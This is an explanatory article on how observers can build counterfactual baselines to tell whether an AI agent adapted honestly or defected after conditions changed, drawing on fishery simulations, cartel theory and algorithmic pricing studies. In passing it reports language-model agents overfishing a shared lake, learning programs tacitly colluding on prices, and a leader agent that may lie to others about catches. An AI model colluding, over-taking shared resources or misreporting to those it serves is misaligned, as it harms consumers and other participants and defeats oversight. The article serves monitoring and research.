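# Counterfactual baselines for judging AI agent behaviour after an environmental change

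## Telling adaptation from defection after conditions change

A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of what a rule-abiding agent would have done in the situation that a real agent faced. Regulators, market monitors and operators of multi-agent systems need such estimates when several AI agents share a resource, a market or an agreement and conditions change: costs rise, a fish stock regrows more slowly, a new rule takes effect. One of the agents then starts to act differently. It may have adjusted as any honest participant would, or it may have used the change as an occasion to take more than its share. A record of its conduct before and after the change cannot separate these possibilities, because it contains nothing about what the honest participant would have done. (The phrase "counterfactual baseline" also names an unrelated device for training agents in teams, which *Counterfactual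 Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced to work out how much one agent's action contributed to the team's reward.)

### Environment, policy and baseline

An agent's environment is everything outside it that determines the results of its actions, including costs, demand, the regrowth of a resource, the rules, and the other agents. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Its conduct is what it does when it follows that policy in a particular environment, so its conduct can change while its policy stays the same. For example, a fisher who always takes a tenth of the stock catches fewer fish when the stock shrinks.

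To judge an agent after conditions change, the observer imagines a compliant agent, one that keeps to the agreed or lawful conduct, in the same position. The compliant agent's policy is the reference policy, and what it would have done under the new conditions is the baseline. A change in conduct that the compliant agent would also have made is legitimate adaptation. Defection is a departure from the agreed or lawful conduct that the new conditions do not explain. The observer has to decide whether to keep the old reference policy or work out a new one for the new conditions. Computing the baseline also requires a description of those conditions, called an environment model, and errors in it can lead the observer to misjudge the agent.

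Conduct needs to be distinguished from policy because good conduct in one environment reveals little about what an agent will do in the next. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five production language models play a game in which six players hold 40 units each and pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their savings with probability p. The group does best by paying nothing when p is below one half and 20 units each when it is above. Four of the five models paid roughly the equal share at every positive level of risk, and four also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only cost them money. Someone who watched these models only at high risk would have seen them cooperate and might have concluded that they were responding to the danger, but the results across risk levels show that most were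 closer to following a habit.

### Splitting a change into two parts

Suppose the agent complied before the change, so that its old conduct equalled the old baseline. Then, by arithmetic alone:

change in conduct = (new baseline − old baseline) + (observed conduct − new baseline)

The difference between the old and new baselines is the adaptation, which is how much a compliant agent would have changed its behaviour. A difference between the agent's observed behaviour and the new baseline is only suspected defection, because a mistake by the agent, slow learning or a badly computed baseline could also cause it.

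*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulated commons for testing language models, in which five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month the agents choose their catches, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to that limit. Suppose instead that the remaining stock multiplies by g, and that the agents have agreed to take equal shares of the largest harvest from a full lake that still lets it refill each month. A total harvest H leaves 100 − H tons, which grow to g(100 − H). The lake refills only if this is at least 100, so H can be at most 100(1 − 1/g), or 20(1 − 1/g) per agent. With g = 2, each agent may take 10 tons. If warmer water or disease cuts g to 1.5, the share falls to 6.67 tons.

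Three agents that all took 10 tons before the fall in growth might respond like this:

| Harvest afterwards | Change in conduct | Adaptation | Suspected defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.67 | −3.33 | −3.33 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | −3.33 | +1.33 |
| 10 | 0 | −3.33 | +3.33 |

The agent whose conduct did not change has the largest excess. This excess matters because it can empty the lake. If all five agents keep taking 10 tons each, they leave 50 tons in the first month, which grow to 75. They take 50 again, and the remaining 25 grow to 37.5. In the third month the lake holds less than their usual 50 tons, and they empty it. An alarm that reacts only to changes in behaviour would not go off. It would go off falsely if growth improved to g = 3 and each agent raised its catch to 13.33 tons, which would neither harm the lake nor break the agreement.

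Comparing the change in an agent's catch with the change in the baseline assumes that the agent complied before conditions changed. An agent that was already cheating might catch 12 tons against a baseline of 10, then cut its catch to 8.67 tons when the baseline drops to 6.67. Its catch falls by 3.33 tons, just as a compliant agent's would, so an observer who compares only the changes will clear it even though it still exceeds the baseline by 2 tons.

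The baseline also depends on the lake's current stock. The figure of 6.67 applies to a full lake. Once overfishing has reduced the stock to 75 tons, the group can take at most 25 tons, or 5 per agent, without shrinking it further, and must take less for the stock to recover. A compliant agent may therefore face a lower baseline because others overfished.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a version of this fishery in which the lake's capacity falls instead of its growth rate. Eight language models played five runs each, and Rehm counted the rounds in which a group caught more than half the current capacity, the most it can take from a full lake whose stock doubles each round and still have it refill. Groups that could not make their own rules exceeded this threshold in 20.8 percent of rounds when capacity stayed at 100, and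 in 59.8 percent when it fell to 65. The groups running GPT-5.4 Mini never exceeded it when capacity was stable, and all lasted the full twelve rounds. When capacity fell, they exceeded it in half their rounds, and every run ended after eight rounds.

Not all of this is clearly defection. Each agent in Rehm's fishery needs 7 tons a round to survive, so the group needs 35, but a lake with a capacity of 65 can yield only 32.5. Groups that had saved their early surplus could just get by. In a group that had not, keeping within the threshold meant that someone starved, and an agreement might well excuse overfishing in that case. The count is also for the whole group, so we can't tell from it which of the five agents took too much.

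Some measures that sound similar do not distinguish adaptation from defection. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) compares how a group fares during a disruption with a reference curve of how the same group fares without one. This is a sensible way to measure how well a group withstands a shock, but it would fail as a test of compliance in the lake example. Five agents who complied by cutting their catch from 10 tons to 6.67 would score two thirds on harvest, while five who kept taking 10 would at first get a perfect score.

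### When the outcome is all anyone sees

In GovSim every catch becomes public after the harvest, but often an observer sees only the outcome. Suppose four agents cut their catch to 6.67 tons, the fifth keeps taking 10, and an observer can see only the size of the stock. Next month the lake holds 95 tons instead of 100. It would also hold 95 if all five had complied and the stock had grown by a factor of 1.425 instead of 1.5.

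Economists have studied this ambiguity in cartels. George Stigler argued in the 1960s that secret price cutting was the main obstacle to collusion. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) turned this idea into a mathematical model. Each firm in the model chooses how much to produce. It sees the market price but not its rivals' output, and the price depends on total output and a random demand shock that no firm observes. A low price can therefore mean that a rival has overproduced or that demand has fallen.

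The firms agree on restricted outputs and a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above the trigger, each firm produces its restricted share. When the price drops below it, they all switch to their higher, competitive outputs for a fixed number of periods, then return to the restricted ones. They do this whatever caused the drop, so weak demand alone can start a price war.

Whether such an arrangement can last depends on whether it is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Take two firms with no production costs and a market price of 300 minus their total output, and suppose they compete for only one period. If each produces 100 units, each earns 10,000, and this is an equilibrium because neither can do better while the other stays at 100. If each produces 75, each earns 11,250, but this is not an equilibrium because either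 firm could raise its output to 112.5 and earn about 12,656 at the other's expense. Green and Porter showed that repeating the game can change this result. A firm that overproduces today gains at once but makes a price war more likely. At the right trigger price and length of war, the two effects balance at the margin, and restricting output also becomes an equilibrium.

In this equilibrium, Green and Porter write, "no firm ever defects from the cartel". Every firm can work out that its rivals have no reason to cheat, so when the price collapses, they all know that low demand caused it. They start the price war anyway, because if they excused low prices whenever they believed no one had cheated, firms could overproduce without risk and restraint would no longer be profitable. The price war deters cheating, but it doesn't imply that anyone cheated. The cartel's agreement requires firms to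 produce more after a price collapse, so an observer who treats the extra output as a breach mistakes compliance for defection. Compliance here means following a policy, which may require very different actions as conditions change.

Green and Porter thought the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. In a numerical example with parameters close to estimates for that cartel, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. Ellison (1994) re-examined the railroad data in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* and found some support for the theory. Ellison also tested a rival account by Rotemberg and Saloner, in which firms do observe demand. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) explains that this difference makes price wars come in booms instead of slumps. An observer who is wrong about what the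 firms can see will therefore expect price wars at the wrong times, even from a cartel whose members all keep to their agreement.

Learning algorithms can reproduce much of the original pattern. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) placed two Q-learning programs in a market of this kind. Such programs learn by trial and error which action pays best in each situation. Demand was randomly high or low, and the two levels differed by 20 units, so a fall in demand had the same effect on price as 20 extra units of output from a rival. Without any instruction to collude, the programs came to earn about 76 percent of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. They raised output after a low price, whether a rival's expansion or weak demand had caused it, and then gradually reduced it again.

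Researchers disagree about how much of a policy one can infer from such a pattern. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of similar programs in a related market where sellers set prices and can see each other's. When they forced one program to cut its price, its rival also cut in 1,013 pairs, which looks like retaliation. But when they forced one to raise its price, which is a cooperative move in a cartel, the rival still cut in 960 pairs. High prices appeared reliably even though these cuts did not make cheating unprofitable. The best available deviation would have raised the deviating program's profit by 17.5 percent on average.

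### Markets reverse the roles

On the lake, agents are expected to cooperate, and one that puts its own interests first is suspected of defecting. Sellers are instead expected to compete independently, because cooperating on prices is illegal. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* recounts that the law has long banned price-fixing. The reference policy for sellers is therefore to compete, and prices above that baseline are suspect. In the two-firm market above, if demand grew from 300 to 330, competing firms would raise the price from 100 to 110. Only an increase beyond those 10 units would need another explanation.

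In Green and Porter's price wars, the low prices that punish a cartel member give customers a period of ordinary competition. Green and Porter argued that these periods may hold a cartel together, whereas some policymakers had taken them as a sign that the cartel was falling apart and that the authorities could leave the market alone. If Green and Porter are right, a regulator who checks prices only during a price war will find the firms close to the competitive baseline and miss the collusion before and after it.

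Most of the evidence about judging algorithms comes from pricing, partly because sellers across much of the economy already let learning algorithms set their prices. Investigators also have to judge these algorithms by their conduct, because the traditional way to catch a cartel is to find the agreement, and programs that never communicate leave little evidence of one. However, Calvano and colleagues point out that in most jurisdictions collusion is illegal because firms communicate and consciously adopt collusive rules, so a price above the competitive baseline is not unlawful in itself.

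The laboratory evidence is also narrower than the number of experiments suggests. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that most of them use Q-learning, and that there is little evidence that real sellers rely on it much. Studies of actual markets avoid that problem, but researchers must estimate costs and demand from outside the firms. One such study, of German petrol stations, linked the adoption of pricing algorithms to a sizeable rise in margins.

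## Old policy or re-optimized policy: choosing the reference

The baseline of 6.67 tons in the fishery example assumes that a compliant agent would recalculate its share once the fish grew more slowly. An observer could instead compare the agent's catch with the 10 tons it took before, or with the catch that would now serve it best. Each choice gives a different reference policy, so the same agent can pass under one and fail under another.

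### Four reference policies

Write π for a policy, e₀ for the environment before the change and e₁ for the environment after it.

- The frozen reference is π₀, the compliant policy from e₀, carried over to e₁ unaltered.
- The indexed reference is a rule r(z) that the parties fixed before the change. It turns observable conditions z, such as the size of the stock, into an action.
- The own-payoff reference is the policy π that maximizes Uᵢ(π, π₋ᵢ; e₁), agent i's own payoff in the new environment, while the other agents' policies π₋ᵢ stay as they are.
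- The agreement reference is agent i's part in the set of policies that maximizes W(π₁, …, πₙ; e₁), where W measures what the agents agreed to achieve.

When the lake is full and the fishery's growth factor g falls from 2 to 1.5, the frozen reference is still 10 tons per agent and the agreement reference is 6.67. An indexed rule gives 6.67 if it uses both the stock and its growth. If it uses only the stock, for example by allowing each agent a tenth of the stock, it gives 10.

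For the own-payoff reference, suppose the other four agents keep taking 10 tons each. The fifth agent can then take the remaining 60 tons and empty the lake. If it takes nothing, the 60 tons grow to 90, the others take 40, and 50 remain for it. After a second month of waiting it could get 35 tons, and after a third 12.5. Splitting the catch doesn't help either, because taking x tons now and the rest next month gives it x + 1.5(60 − x) − 40 = 50 − 0.5x tons, which is never more than 50. The agent therefore does best by taking all 60 tons at once.

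| Reference | Baseline (tons) | Catch of 8 | Catch of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 10 | passes | fails |
| Indexed to stock only | 10 | passes | fails |
| Indexed to stock and growth | 6.67 | fails | fails |
| Own payoff, others taking 10 | 60 | passes | passes |
| Agreement's objective | 6.67 | fails | fails |

The term "re-optimized" is therefore meaningless until the observer names the objective. An agent that destroys the fishery passes when judged against the own-payoff reference, though it would not have passed before the change. In a twelve-month game at g = 2, the lake refills every month, so a selfish agent whose neighbours each take 10 tons does best by also taking 10 until the last month, when it takes the remaining 60. Slower growth makes it profitable to defect immediately, so the defection counts as adaptation under this reference.

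The result also depends on what the observer assumes about the others. If they cut their catches to 6.67 tons, the lake can still refill, and the selfish agent does best by taking 6.67 as well until the final month. (Letting all five re-optimize together means solving for an equilibrium, which is a separate calculation.)

### Naming the objective

Observers who give the agreement priority can still disagree about its purpose. Rehm counts a run of the fishery as a success if it lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves, whether or not the group has expelled members. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls to 56 tons, so it can yield 28 tons a round when five agents need 35. Groups that could make their own laws succeeded in 2.5 percent of runs. With extended reasoning, they succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, every time by reducing their membership. They also succeeded in 11 of 40 with a starting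 treasury of 100 units, but in ten of those all five members stayed. Both solutions would be acceptable when judged against a reference optimized for Rehm's measure, but the expulsions would count as wrong against one optimized for keeping all five agents in the group.

Chess avoids this difficulty because nobody disputes that the players are trying to win. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to see how optimal play changes under alternative rules that former world champion Vladimir Kramnik proposed. The survey contrasts this with the field's usual practice of evaluating policies in a fixed environment.

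In a market, the own-payoff reference is much closer to compliance, since the law expects each seller to pursue its own profit. In the two-firm market, when demand grows from 300 to 330, the best reply to a rival that stays at 100 units is 115. Once both firms have adjusted, each produces 110. If both had kept their output at 100, the price would have been 130 instead of 110, and each would have earned 13,000 instead of 12,100. An observer who used the old output as the reference would clear the firms for staying at 100 units, while one who used the old price of 100 would condemn even the competitive price increase to 110.

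The own-payoff reference can also excuse collusion. In Green and Porter's cartel, the threat of a price war makes restraint each firm's most profitable policy, so every member passes if the observer holds the rivals' policies fixed, including their threats. To detect the collusion, the observer has to hold fixed only the rivals' current output and ignore how they would retaliate. The most profitable response to a rival producing 75 units is then 112.5 units, so a firm that also produces 75 falls short of the reference.

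### The case for a frozen reference

With a frozen reference, agents know in advance what will count as a breach. The observer needs to know what the agents agreed and what they did, but not what they want or how fast fish grow. *Claude's constitution*, in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, gives similar reasons for clear rules: they are predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. It also warns that rigid rules can lead to poor results in situations their authors did not foresee.

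How hard a reference is to manipulate matters when the agent can dispute the verdict. Under the agreement reference, an agent that took 8 tons can claim that growth fell only to 1.67, which would make 8 tons its fair share. An agent accused of taking 12 tons against a frozen limit of 10 can't make that argument.

These advantages depend on the parties having written the policy down. If the observer has to infer it from past conduct, several policies may fit the record. An agent that took 10 tons every month from a full lake might have been following any of these:

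| Possible policy | Before the change | Full lake, g = 1.5 | Lake at 75 tons, g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 10 tons | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take a tenth of the stock | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Take a fifth of the sustainable catch | 10 | 6.67 | 5 |

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this problem remains even for an agent that understands its old environment perfectly and always chooses what it believes is best. In one example, a medical AI has learned the exact effects of two treatments. Doctors then want to use it for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, and the record is consistent with the AI believing that, for these patients, one treatment is anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the other, so an observer cannot tell which it will choose.

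### The Lucas critique and the case for re-optimizing

The best-known argument against holding behaviour fixed comes from macroeconomics. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticized the way economists used statistical models to advise governments. Economists estimated from past data how households and firms responded to incomes, taxes and prices. To evaluate a new policy, they changed the policy in the model but kept the estimated responses. Lucas objected that people had chosen those responses to suit the old policy and would choose others under a new one.

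One of Lucas's examples is inflation. Sellers see the price of their own product at once but can only estimate prices in general, and they produce more when their own price looks relatively high. In simplified form:

output = normal output + b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

While sellers expect 2 percent inflation, a year of 4 percent inflation raises output by 2b, and inflation and output appear dependably linked in the data. But if a government relies on that link and keeps inflation at 4 percent, sellers come to expect 4 percent and output returns to normal.

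The strength of the response, b, also depends on the environment. In Lucas's model it is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level. If the two variances start out equal and σ² then triples, this fraction falls from one half to one quarter, because a rise in the seller's own price is now more likely to be part of a general rise. The seller responds half as strongly as before, although its aims have not changed. An observer who used the old response as the baseline would think the seller was deliberately holding back output.

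Later work applies the argument to simulations. *ADAGE* (2025) raises it against agent-based models, in which programmers usually fix each simulated agent's behaviour by hand, and proposes agents that adapt as their environment changes. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) extends it to AI systems that learn from data to predict how an economy will develop. The paper argues that a system trained under one policy cannot in general predict behaviour under another, however much data it has from the old policy. It argues that predicting the new behaviour requires solving for the new decision rules.

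Auctions show the same effect on a small scale. Suppose two bidders each value an item at between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. If the winner pays its own bid, each does best by bidding half its value, but if the winner pays the loser's bid, each should bid its full value. A bidder who values the item at 60 doubles its bid from 30 to 60 when the rule changes, without collusion. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer, 2019) uses a similar change to explain why past bids alone cannot predict future ones.

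Peysakhovich and colleagues also list what an analyst normally has to assume to make such a prediction. The agents must have reached an equilibrium before the change and must reach another after it. Their past actions must fit only one set of preferences, the new rules must have only one equilibrium, and the analyst must have described every agent's rewards correctly. They say that these assumptions rarely hold exactly, so the reliability of a judgement based on a re-optimized reference depends on how accurate the analyst's model is.

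Lucas's argument is also about prediction, whereas a reference policy sets a standard. It shows that a frozen policy poorly predicts what a goal-seeking agent will do in new conditions, but not that the agent is entitled to act that way. A selfish fisher may well switch from 10 tons to 60 when growth slows, and an observer who predicted the switch could still call it a defection.

The stronger reason to re-optimize a standard is that inertia can do harm. AI safety researchers encountered this problem when they tried to prevent side effects by penalizing agents for changing the world from a baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) found that if the baseline is the world's state when the agent starts, the agent interferes with changes happening around it. One remedy is to use the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. However,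 *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing is not always safe. A self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will leave the road. In the fishery, doing nothing means continuing to take 10 tons, which a frozen reference permits until the lake is empty.

### Rules that already respond to conditions

A frozen rule can still produce different actions as conditions change, and fisheries managers write rules with this in mind. ICCAT's *NALB MSE* describes such a rule for North Atlantic albacore tuna. Every three years managers estimate the size of the stock and use the rule to set an annual catch limit, so the limit rises and falls while the rule stays the same. The rule allows fishing at up to 80 percent of the rate that would give the largest sustainable catch, and it lowers the rate as soon as the estimated stock drops below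 the size that supports that catch.

An indexed rule like this has much of the predictability of a frozen reference without always punishing sensible adaptation, but the parties have to foresee which conditions will matter. Suppose the lake's five agents had agreed that each would take a tenth of the stock every month. When growth falls to 1.5, they still leave half the fish, and the stock shrinks by a quarter each month. The decline is slower than with constant catches of 10 tons, but even though all five agents keep to the rule, fewer than 5 tons remain after eleven months. Below 5 tons, the fishery in the simulation by Piatti and colleagues collapses for good.

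Rules can also respond too slowly. WCPFC's *Conservation and Management Measure on a Management Procedure for South Pacific Albacore* (2025), which took effect in February 2026, compares the recent condition of the stock with its average for 2017 to 2019. When the ratio is between 0.94 and 1.29, the formula gives a catch limit of 56,096 tonnes, and at 0.37 it gives 10,293. But the limit may fall by no more than 5 percent from one three-year period to the next. If the ratio suddenly dropped from 1 to 0.37, the next limit would be 53,291 tonnes, and with cuts of 5 percent every three years, it would take about a century to reach 10,293.

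The measure therefore has an escape clause for "exceptional circumstances", meaning events outside the scenarios in which scientists tested the rule. The parties could use such a clause to avoid any limit they disliked, so managers restrict its use. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure*, which covers southern bluefin tuna, says the clause is not for "tinkering" with catch limits. It reports that in 2012 an aerial survey gave a very low reading, at the edge of the range scientists had tested. The scientists called for further analysis but recommended leaving that year's limit unchanged, because the rule then in force had worked in simulations with low numbers of young fish.

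### What the reference is allowed to know

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) uses a version of the fishery with a random growth factor. Each cycle, the agents choose their catches before the factor takes a new value between 1.0 and 3.0. Suppose five agents each take 10 tons from a full lake of 100 tons. The lake refills if the factor is at least 2, which happens half the time. An observer who computes the baseline afterwards, from the factor that actually occurred, will accuse the agents of overfishing in half of these cycles, although they did the same thing each time with the same information. Only a catch of zero is certain to pass this test, because the factor can be as low as 1.0.

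American utility regulation avoids this kind of hindsight. When regulators decide whether a power company may charge its customers for an investment, they ask whether the decision to invest was prudent. In 1986 an appeals court held in *Violet v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* that prudence depends on what managers "knew, or could have known" when they incurred the costs. NASUCA's *What Is Prudence?* (2026) gives the same test and adds that some jurisdictions require the company to justify its decision, while others require only that the decision was not unreasonable.

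The wording "could have known" means that ignorance does not excuse an agent that chose not to look. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes examining how well an AI system could predict the results of its actions, much as courts have used manufacturers' internal risk assessments to establish which hazards the manufacturers could foresee. If a fishing agent's own forecast showed the lake shrinking, the shrinkage counts as something the agent could have known.

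Agents in the same environment may also know different things. In the elected-leadership fishery, only the leader sees how much each agent really caught, and it may lie to the others about it. A follower that takes too much because it believed a false report has a defence that the leader lacks.

The observer must also decide whether the reference starts from the lake as it is or as it would have been if everyone had complied from the beginning. Once overfishing has cut the stock to 75 tons, a compliant agent's share is 5 tons, but with full compliance it would still be 6.67 tons. A catch of 6 tons is therefore too large if the reference starts from the actual lake, but acceptable if it starts from the lake under full compliance.

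Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, favour judging agents in the situations they actually meet, because an agent that never stops learning may be unable to carry out an ideal sequence of actions. Their measure, a form of regret, averages how much better an agent would have done by changing its policy from each situation it reached. They concede that it cannot properly rank two agents, because different agents bring about different situations. In the fishery, starting afresh each month has the further drawback that an agent can drain most of the lake in one month, behave well afterwards and still have eleven clean months out of twelve. The observer therefore has to consider the size of each breach as well as the number of breaches.

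### How long the reference has to learn

How quickly a compliant agent adapts depends on how it finds out about the change. Lucas thought economists had some hope of forecasting how people would respond to a new rule if the government announced and explained it. If the government began to act differently without announcing it, he thought people would discover the pattern gradually and outsiders could not predict how they would adjust.

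Suppose nobody announces the fall in growth. The agents take 10 tons each in the first month as usual, and the first sign of the change is a stock of 75 tons instead of 100. A compliant agent would cut its catch to 5 tons only after seeing that. A catch of 8 tons is therefore 2 tons below the baseline in the first month and 3 tons above it in the second.

If growth also varies at random, the agents need longer to detect a fall. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.58, about the same as in the elected-leadership fishery, and its average falls from 2 to 1.5. One bad month is weak evidence, because the fall is smaller than the usual variation. Over six months, the standard error of the average is 0.58/√6, or 0.24, and the fall is about twice that. But if the agents keep taking half the stock during those six months, only 18 tons will be left at average growth of 1.5. A compliant agent might have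 to cut its catch when it only suspects a fall, and the data do not determine whether the agreement requires that.

Improvements can be harder to notice than setbacks. If the growth factor rises from 2 to 3, the 50 tons left in the lake would grow to 150, but the lake holds only 100. It refills to 100 tons, as it did before, so agents that watch only the stock have no reason to raise their catches.

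Learning programs may take longer still. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) trained pairs of Q-learning sellers and measured their profits on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (perfect collusion). During training, the pairs averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on their costs. They took over two million rounds on average to settle, which is nearly four years at one price a minute. The researchers then froze the policies and matched each program with a rival from a different training run. Collusion disappeared on average and did not return however long the programs ran. When the programs could keep learning, fairly high collusion returned, but again only after many rounds.

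Testing a frozen copy of such a program against a new rival could therefore show nearly competitive prices even if the program in the market was learning to collude again. A compliant reference also needs the right amount of learning time, because too little may lead the observer to condemn honest agents that are still learning, and too much can let a defector pass as a slow learner.

Parties can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing on the delay in advance. WCPFC has scheduled the first run of its albacore rule for 2026, using data up to 2024, and the result sets the catch limit for 2027 to 2029. Unless the commission intervenes, fleets will comply in 2029 by keeping to a limit based on data at least five years old.

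## Running a reference policy in a model of the new environment

In the fishery, a one-line formula turns the agreement into a baseline. Most real environments are too complex for that, so the observer has to simulate the new conditions, put the reference policy in the agent's place and record what the policy does.

### The procedure

1. Fit a model of the new environment to data from after the change, or adjust an older model for whatever has changed.
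2. Fix the reference policy, including what it may observe and how fast it may learn.
3. Start the simulation in the state the real agent was in when conditions changed.
4. Use the same random draws for weather, demand and other chance events as the real agent faced.
5. Repeat the run many times, varying any draws that the observer does not know.
6. Compare the agent's conduct with the reference policy's conduct across the runs.

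*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar procedure to train language models that answer questions by searching documents. The software saves the state of the search tools before each decision. It can then restart from that state twice, once with the chosen action and once with an alternative, and let the same frozen policy finish both runs. A run scores 1 if the final answer and its supporting evidence are both correct, and 0 otherwise. The average difference between the two scores estimates the value of choosing that action over the alternative.

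The alternative may depend on what happened before the decision, but not on the decision itself. Meng and colleagues explain why with the extreme case of an alternative that always copies the chosen action, which makes the difference between them zero however bad the action is. An observer who adjusts the reference policy after seeing what the agent did runs a similar risk.

Using the same random draws in the runs being compared makes luck less likely to be mistaken for misconduct. Suppose a fishery's growth varies randomly, so that its stock after a year has a standard deviation of 20 tons under either of two policies. With separate draws, the difference between the two stocks has a variance of 20² + 20² = 800. If shared draws give the stocks a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 800 − 2 × 0.9 × 20 × 20 = 80, and the observer needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision.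 The reference policy must not have access to the draws in advance, because the real agent lacked that information.

Repeating the runs reduces sampling noise. About 3,000 pairs of runs are enough to estimate a difference in score to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, according to a formula from Meng and colleagues. But if the simulation misrepresents the environment, the estimate will be of the wrong quantity, however many runs are done.

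The starting state can be wrong too. Meng and colleagues restored saved states almost 40,000 times and found no mismatches, but they were restoring software, whereas an observer of a fishery has to start from an estimate of the stock.

### Detecting the change with a fixed policy

Before fitting a new model, the observer needs evidence that the environment changed. The judged agent's behaviour is poor evidence, because the agent may have changed its policy instead. The observer can avoid this problem by running a program and holding its policy fixed. If the pattern of its results then changes, the cause must lie outside the program.

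Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, tried this in a simulated maze of 25 squares. Their program always chose the same move in the same square, but each move had a 20 percent chance of slipping sideways, so its route varied. They generated 1,000 trips and compared each route with the best one by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Then they altered the maze's probabilities at random and used a t-test to check whether the average count had changed.

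The count detected all four levels of disturbance. Its average rose from 2.65 to 2.75 at the lowest level, fell to 2.19 at the second and rose to 3.05 at the third, so it showed that the maze had changed but not by how much. Some other ways of comparing routes missed the smallest disturbance. None gave a false alarm when Lee and Shim compared two sets of trips through an unchanged maze. However, the test included each trip several times, as overlapping stretches of the same route, so the very small p-values probably overstate the evidence.

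An observer could run a similar program on the lake, one that always takes a small fixed share of the fish. But the other agents are part of that program's environment, so its results would look the same whether growth had slowed or one of those agents had overfished. An agent that overfished could therefore cause the change that seems to excuse its behaviour.

### Replaying the other agents or letting them respond

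The simulation also has to include the other agents. The simplest choice is to replay the actions they actually took. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe this option for testing self-driving cars, in which the surrounding cars follow predefined paths, often from recordings. They call it simple but unrealistic. For example, a car on a recorded path won't slow down to let another car merge.

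Take the earlier case in which growth falls to 1.5 and only one of the five agents keeps taking 10 tons, so that the stock comes back to 95. Suppose the other four see what happened and take 10 tons each the next month, and the stock falls to 67.5. The observer then simulates a compliant agent in place of the one that defected:

| The other four in the simulation | Stock after two months | Loss due to the defector | Compliant catch in month three |
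|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat their recorded catches | 80 | 12.5 | 5.33 |
| Keep complying | 100 | 32.5 | 6.67 |

With replay, the four retaliate in the simulation against an offence that never took place there. This understates the damage the defector did and makes its next baseline too low.

Letting the simulated agents respond avoids this error, but then the observer must know their policies. If the four would have raised their catches in the second month anyway, the replay was right, and an observer who simulates them as still complying will blame the defector for 20 tons too many. Wang and colleagues warn that a simulated driver tuned on real traffic may move much like a human driver but still interact badly with other cars. Replay is safest over short periods, before the others have had time to react, and in large groups where one agent hardly affects the rest.

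### How model error becomes baseline error

If the observer estimates the lake's growth at 1.6 when it is 1.5, the calculated compliant catch from a full lake is 7.5 tons instead of 6.67. An agent that takes 7.5 tons then passes when it should fail. The error can become much larger over many steps, because each simulated month starts from the previous month's incorrect result.

A result called the simulation lemma limits this growth. Suppose the same policy runs for H steps in the real environment and in the model, starting from the same state and earning between 0 and 1 at each step. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state are within ε of the true ones in total variation. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.) The expected total earnings then differ by at most

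ε × H(H − 1)/2

To see why, imagine running the policy in the model and in the new environment side by side, with their random outcomes made to agree as often as possible. The two runs separate with probability at most ε at each step, so they have separated after t steps with probability at most tε. They receive the same rewards until they separate, and afterwards their rewards differ by at most 1 per step. The first reward comes before any transition, the second after one transition, and so on, so the expected total rewards over H steps differ by at most ε(0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)), or εH(H − 1)/2. If the model's rewards are also off by up to ρ each, the bound increases by ρH.

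Some versions of the lemma measure the error as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation, so they divide by 4 instead of 2. If the policy runs forever and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the same argument gives εγ/(1 − γ)².

With ε = 0.02, the bound is 1.32 over 12 steps and 5.52 over 24. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the possible error because the model has twice as many chances to make a mistake, and each mistake affects more later steps.

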